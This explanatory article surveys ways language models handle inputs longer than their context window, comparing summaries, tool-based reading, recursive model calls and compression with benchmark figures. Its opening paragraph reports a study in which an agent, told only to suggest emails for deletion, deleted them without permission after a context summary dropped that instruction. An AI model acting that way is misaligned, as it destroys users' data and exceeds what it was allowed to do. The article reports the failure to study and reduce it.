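Losing an instruction when context is summarised can cause damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarised. After the summary, it received a message to continue and deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

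In the wider tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions, compared with 81 per cent overall in the real sessions. The tests were harder, partly because many placed a single instruction at the start of 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations, and most of the summarising models were small. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, some summaries kept about 90 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also propose a separate program that collects the user's standing instructions and adds them to every summary, which preserved over 90 per cent of the instructions. Another remedy is to keep the original text outside the window. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe summaries with links to every original message, and report that their agent beat Claude Code on a test at every length from 32,000 tokens to a million. Both work for the company that makes the agent. When Salle and colleagues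 only saved the old context to a file, scores did not improve, possibly because an agent does not search the file without a sign that something is missing.

### Reading through tools

An agent can also leave the data in files from the start and read only the parts it asks for. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of 13 programming agents and finds that at least eight let the model run keyword searches. The model searches for a word, reads the lines around each match and uses what it finds to choose the next search. Unlike a single search, this can follow clues from one part of the data to another. But the agent may stop too soon. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that found where a program uses a function but never reached the function's own code.

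#### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, extend this idea by letting the model's own code call other models. Their method, RLM, works as follows:

1. Store the whole input as a variable in a Python program, outside the context window.
2. Tell the main model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
3. Let the model write code that searches the input, cuts it up and sends pieces to other model calls, each with an empty window.
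4. Store the results in further variables and show the main model only a short extract of anything the code prints.
5. Repeat until the code puts an answer in a variable reserved for it.

A loop can make thousands of calls, so the model can cover an input far larger than its window. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, which accepted 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the extra calls. The research task had 150 questions, each on 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every entry in a list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare almost every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

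| Method | Code questions (23,000–4.2M tokens) | Research (6–11M) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole text in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Running summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode agent, data in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without extra model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
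| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the research questions, whose documents far exceeded the window, RLM with one level of calls cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading all the documents with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 if they fit in its window. But OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent with the data in a file, scored slightly higher than RLM. When the answer depends on a few documents, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the data outside the window.

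The extra calls matter more when the answer depends on every entry. They raised the OOLONG score from 36.0 to 56.0, because deciding what an entry means takes a language model, while code alone has to rely on keywords. The method helped even though these inputs fitted easily in GPT-5's window.

A small replication, Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), gave mixed results. It tested two open-weight models on OOLONG inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens, with 20 questions per condition.

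| Model and test | Direct reading | One level of calls | Two levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.2, needle test | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, needle test | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from zero is partly an artefact, because in that test the model had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. On the needle test, its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds with one level of calls and to 344.5 seconds with two. Kimi K2 did much better on OOLONG when it read the inputs directly. The method can therefore make results worse when the input fits and the model already handles it well.

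How well the method works also depends on the model that writes the code. In tests by Theologitis and colleagues, RLM with a small Qwen model answered only 27.4 per cent of the CorpusQA questions, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 searched the same documents and answered 70 per cent. R3Con with the small model scored about as well as Claude Code and cost $439 for the whole test, compared with $1,625. R3Con prescribes the steps, so the small model didn't have to devise a good strategy.

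Giving each extra call its own tools may also help. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the plain model calls with complete agents. On 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of up to four million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.36 per cent with this method, compared with 71.75 per cent with an ordinary programming agent.

### Compressing the input

Compression shortens the data before the model reads it. Removing words by a general rule is risky. LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the tokens it rates as least important, kept none of the users' instructions in Wang and colleagues' three main tests.

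Compression does less harm when it is designed for the task. In a test with 70 programming problems, *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) found that shortened versions of files worked as well as whole files and used about a third as many tokens. But the test supplied the right files in advance, so it did not measure the difficulty of finding them.

**Text as images.** A program can turn pages of text into pictures for a model that accepts images. A page of 500 words takes about 670 tokens as text. A picture of the page would take 61 per cent fewer if it used 258 tokens, the number Gemini used for a video frame. This helps only if the print stays legible, and a misread digit in an account number can look as plausible as the right one.

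**Learned memory.** Developers can train a model to decide what to keep. MemAgent, a 14-billion-parameter model, learned to maintain a fixed-size memory while reading a text in pieces. In tests by Theologitis and colleagues, it answered only 7.9 per cent of the CorpusQA questions. On *Dracula*, its memory gradually lost the deaths on the ship before the model reached the evidence that Dracula had been aboard. Epoch AI suggests that a learned key-value cache could preserve more of an agent's experience than a summary in words. Such a cache would replace the stored results for a long text with a much smaller set.

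A developer can also train the model further on the data, so that some of the information is stored in its weights and takes up no room in the context window. The model may then answer from what it has learned, but it cannot look up the exact wording, and the extra training can weaken its other abilities. The method therefore suits general knowledge of a subject better than individual records.

### Ten million tokens of server logs

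Suppose an online shop has a day of server logs with 200,000 lines of 50 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and its model accepts at most one million. The shop wants to know why payments began to fail at 14:00 and how many times its database timed out that day. The payments failed because a security certificate expired at 14:00, as a notice logged at 09:12 had warned.

| Method | Finding the cause | Counting the timeouts |
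|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Likely to fail, because the notice and the failures are in different pieces | Possible, if a program adds up results from small pieces |
| Retrieval with one search | Finds the failed payments but probably not the notice | Fails, because ten passages of 256 tokens hold about 50 lines |
| Running summaries | Likely to drop the notice hours before it matters | Possible only if the running total survives every summary |
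| Reading through tools | Likely to succeed with two or three searches | Exact if the wording is known |
| General compression | Risky, because the notice is a single ordinary line | Unreliable if it removes repeated lines |

To find the cause, an agent could search for payment errors and read the lines around 14:00. These show a failed secure connection, so it searches for "certificate" and finds the notice. It might read 1,000 lines, or 50,000 tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million tokens, reading them once costs $0.10, but the total is higher because the agent resends its growing context at each step. Splitting the log would send all 10 million tokens and cost about $20. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) suggests using agents that hand pieces to sub-agents to find the cause of a failure in a very long log. This would help if the agent did not know what to search for.

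To count the database timeouts, a short program can find every line containing "DB_TIMEOUT" without a language model. But this search would miss timeouts that another part of the shop's software may record in different words, such as "no reply from database after 30 s". To include these, a program can replace the numbers and identifiers in every line with placeholders and group the lines that become identical. If this leaves 800 patterns, they take at most 40,000 tokens. The model marks the patterns that describe a timeout, and the program adds up the number of lines that match them.

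The result can still be wrong. If the model misses a pattern that occurs 900 times, the count is 900 too low. The shop can check for this by reading the most common unmarked patterns and a random sample of the lines the model did not mark.

### Longer windows or better selection

Longer windows have made some of these methods unnecessary. Few people would now split a 5,000-token report as BERT's users had to. On the factory manuals, the research papers and CorpusQA, reading the whole text was more accurate than retrieval when the text fitted. A longer window also means fewer summaries, so there are fewer chances to lose an instruction.

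Epoch AI considers what a context window of 10 billion tokens would make possible. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer work, while 10 billion cover eight months. With the larger window, an agent could keep the full record of its work instead of a summary. Epoch AI assumed that windows would keep growing quickly, but those of the leading models have since levelled off near a million tokens. Epoch AI also warns that 10-billion-token inputs could be too slow and expensive to process without much better hardware and methods.

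Selecting part of the data can help even when all of it fits in the window. On CorpusQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro became much less accurate at lengths that fitted in its window. On OOLONG, GPT-5 did better when it sent pieces to other model calls than when it read the whole input, which filled only half its window. Part of this advantage may disappear as models improve, since Kimi K2 did better without such help. The cost difference is harder to remove, because reading all of a 200,000-line log when an agent needs only 1,000 lines still means paying for the other 199,000.

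Longer windows are therefore most likely to replace splitting and retrieval when a collection fits and people query it repeatedly, especially if caching makes rereading cheap. They are a poor substitute for code that counts or calculates. Even if all 10 million tokens of the shop's logs fitted in the window, a program would count the timeouts faster, more cheaply and more reliably than a model.
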